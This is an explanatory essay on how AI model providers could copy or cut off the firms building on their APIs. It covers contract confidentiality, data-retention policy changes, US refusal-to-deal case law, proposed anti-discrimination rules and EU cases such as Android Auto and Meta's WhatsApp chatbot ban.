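When Harvey sends a request, the provider receives Harvey's instructions to the model and the text of the lawyer's documents, and the provider's model produces the answer. The instructions alone may reveal how Harvey breaks a legal task into steps. The provider also knows how many tokens each customer uses, when, and on which models. It usually can't see what the lawyer does with the answer.

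The contracts protect the content of requests quite well. Anthropic must keep it confidential, use it only to carry out the contract, and not train models on it. It would probably break these terms if an employee read Harvey's instructions to improve a rival legal plugin. OpenAI promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services without their explicit agreement. Google makes a similar promise to paying customers. But it can use requests made through its free version to develop its products, and human reviewers may read them, so a start-up that tests its idea there could be giving Google permission to learn from it. In most of Europe, the stricter rules for paying customers also apply to the free version.

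The contracts protect usage figures less clearly. If a customer's token use rises fourteenfold in six months, as Harvey's did, the provider learns, without reading any documents, that lawyers want the product. Google applies different data rules to token counts and performance measures than to the content of requests. Madsen and Vellodi's work on imitation suggests that this kind of information can be enough to make copying profitable, because it shows which products succeed. A promise not to train on customers' documents doesn't prevent a provider from using the figures this way.

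Customers would also struggle to prove a breach. Anthropic could say it developed the idea independently, and its terms exclude independently developed information from the duty of confidentiality. Even a customer with proof might recover little. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $10 million a year and loses $30 million in profits to a copied product. The standard terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the last 12 months' fees, so the customer could recover at most $10 million and might get nothing. It could still ask a court to order Anthropic to stop the breach.

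### The change to data retention

For customers with very sensitive data, the safest arrangement is zero data retention, in which the provider deletes requests and answers once it has processed them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all requests to its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention. Anthropic said that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through.

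By default, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers could read them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm, and a log recorded each access. This did not satisfy many banks, hospitals and law firms, which have their own legal limits on who may see certain files. An application firm that sells to them would also have to explain why another company was storing its clients' documents.

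Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI began testing a system that detects misuse and sends the company only a narrow warning, without the underlying conversation.

Anthropic revised its retention policy in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated software looks for signs of serious misuse over time and sends warnings to the customer, whose own staff can investigate. Anthropic planned to make the system widely available later in the autumn, and restored zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible customers in the meantime. The June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise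 Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

Cognition and Rogo, which sells AI to financial firms, both endorsed the new system. It gives application firms a better answer when clients ask who holds their data. It does less to ease their fear that Anthropic will copy them, because Anthropic still processes every request and knows how much each customer buys. The June rule was weak evidence that Anthropic planned to copy customers, since the company could already count their tokens and its terms still barred it from training on the stored text. Anthropic seems to have changed its mind because it risked losing large customers, including most of the biggest American banks.

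### Refusal to deal in the United States

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The leading case on refusal to deal, a supplier's decision not to sell to a rival, is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. A 1996 law required Verizon to let rival phone companies use its local network in New York. Trinko, a law firm that was a customer of one rival, complained that Verizon was filling rivals' orders slowly to drive away their customers. The Court held that this did not break competition law.

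The Court reasoned that companies might invest less if they had to share what they built, and that rivals might not bother to build their own. It also said that judges would have to set the price and terms of access, which they are badly placed to do, and that forcing competitors to deal with each other could make it easier for them to collude. Regulators were already supervising Verizon's network, so the Court saw less need for competition law to intervene.

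The Court allowed a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case about ski resorts. The owner of three of the four mountains in Aspen had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then ended the arrangement and refused to sell tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. Its willingness to give up this income suggested that it wanted to weaken the rival. The Court in *Trinko* described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids.

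A federal judge applied these principles to an API in 2021. The Federal Trade Commission had accused Facebook of letting outside apps connect to its network only if they didn't compete with it. The judge held that this general policy was lawful, but that cutting off a particular app that already had access might not be. Facebook's cut-offs were too old for the court to act on.

By that reasoning, Anthropic's ban on competing products is probably legal. Windsurf would have had a better argument than most, since it was an existing customer offering to pay. But it would first have had to show that Anthropic had a monopoly or was close to getting one, and American courts rarely find this when a company has less than half the market. Anthropic could also have argued that computing capacity was scarce and that it could sell the same capacity to someone else, so unlike the ski company, it gave up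 no money.

### Why a cut-off may not work

A cut-off does serious damage only if the customer has no good alternative. The application firm in the earlier example earned 25 from its niche. If it could earn 23 with the next-best model, being cut off would cost it 2 plus the expense of switching. Brookings noted in March 2026 that the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all improved at coding by similar amounts, and that open-weight models from China gave customers who were cut off another option.

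The cut-offs so far support this. Windsurf kept operating with Gemini and other models. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* reports that Wu told xAI's staff losing Claude would hurt their productivity but push them to build their own coding products. Six months later, SpaceX had a coding model trained with Cursor. The cut-off may even have sped up the competition it was meant to slow down, though xAI had good reasons to build a coding model anyway.

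Brookings warns that this protection depends on the providers behaving differently from one another. If all three entered the legal market and refused to supply legal software companies, Harvey would have to rely on open-weight models. It would almost certainly be illegal for the providers to agree to do this, but each could make the same decision independently.

A provider whose customers can easily switch to another model doesn't have a monopoly, so it can legally cut off a rival, but doing so has little effect. The law helps application firms least when one model is clearly better for a particular job but its owner has only 40% of the market. A firm cut off from that model could lose many of its customers and still have no case.

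### A rule against discrimination

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university institute, has proposed filling this gap with a ban on unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions. Brookings supports the proposal. A provider could still give a discount to a customer that spends $100 million a year and refuse it to one that spends $1 million. But if it gave a bank the discount, it could not refuse it to a legal software company of the same size on the grounds that the company competes with the provider's plugins.

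*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes a broader version. It compares AI models to railways and telephone networks, which had to serve everyone on fair terms. Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt institute, and Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. Their proposal would stop model providers from cutting off a customer because it competes with them in another market, or from slowing competitors down while giving their own applications faster service. It would also ban providers from using customers' data to build copycat products, and that ban might cover the usage figures that current contracts leave open.

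The comparison with railways is weaker than it sounds. A farmer often had one railway nearby, while Replit moved most of its AI spending to another provider in days. There are also practical objections to the rule, some of which follow from *Trinko*:

- A provider could comply by withholding its best model from every customer and using it only in its own products. The rule has to cover those products to prevent this, but a provider doesn't normally send itself a bill, so a regulator would have to work out what it pays.
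- That calculation can hide the problem. Suppose that 80 of Claude Code's subscribers do ten tasks a month and 20 do a hundred. At the API prices used in the coding example, the average subscriber's usage would cost $134, well below the $200 subscription, so Anthropic would seem to be treating rivals fairly. A rival that attracted mostly heavy users would still lose money on them.
- Equal treatment may reduce discounts. OpenAI could take 30% off for Replit without cutting its prices for anyone else. If it had to offer the same to every similar customer, it might have offered less.
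- Safety sometimes requires unequal treatment, such as giving a powerful model only to customers whose security the provider has checked. A provider could also use safety as an excuse, and a regulator might need months to find out which it was.

A narrower law would reduce some of these problems. Congress could let providers bar customers from training rival models but not from building rival applications, which is roughly what OpenAI's and Google's terms already do. It could also require providers to give several months' notice before ending an application firm's access, except when there is an urgent security risk. That notice would have given Windsurf time to prepare. Neither rule would require a regulator to set prices, though a provider could still charge its rivals too much.

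Brookings considers any such law unlikely in the current Congress. Ramzanali and Wheeler suggest that the states could act instead.

### Europe and the WhatsApp cases

European law is tougher on dominant companies. Until recently, a firm that wanted access to a dominant company's platform usually had to show that it couldn't do business without that access. In February 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this requirement in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an app for charging electric cars. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for outside apps, refusing one of them can be illegal even if the app is viable without the platform. Security risks or technical obstacles may still justify a refusal.

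An API for AI models is built for use in other companies' products, so an application firm would have a better case in Europe than in America. It would still have to prove that the model provider is dominant, which the European Commission considers unlikely when a company has less than 40% of the market.

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. It limits how they can favour their own products and bars them from using their business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler think these rules would suit AI models well, but report that the Commission decided not to extend the act to generative AI services.

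The most relevant European dispute so far is over model providers' own access to WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced that from 15 January 2026 companies could no longer offer general AI chatbots through the app's business service. A bank could still use AI to answer its customers there, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said that the chatbots strained a system designed for other purposes, and that people could reach them in many other ways.

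Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December 2025 while its investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose a similar temporary order. Such orders are rare in EU competition cases, but they matter a great deal to a firm that has lost access. Few start-ups could wait the seven years or so that the Commission took to reach a decision on Google's shopping service.

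In March 2026 Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee on each message. That shifted the dispute from access to price. If the fee were 5 cents, for example, a user who received 300 replies a month would cost a chatbot's maker $15, which would be hard to recover from a free product. Meta doesn't have to pay another company to offer its own assistant on WhatsApp.
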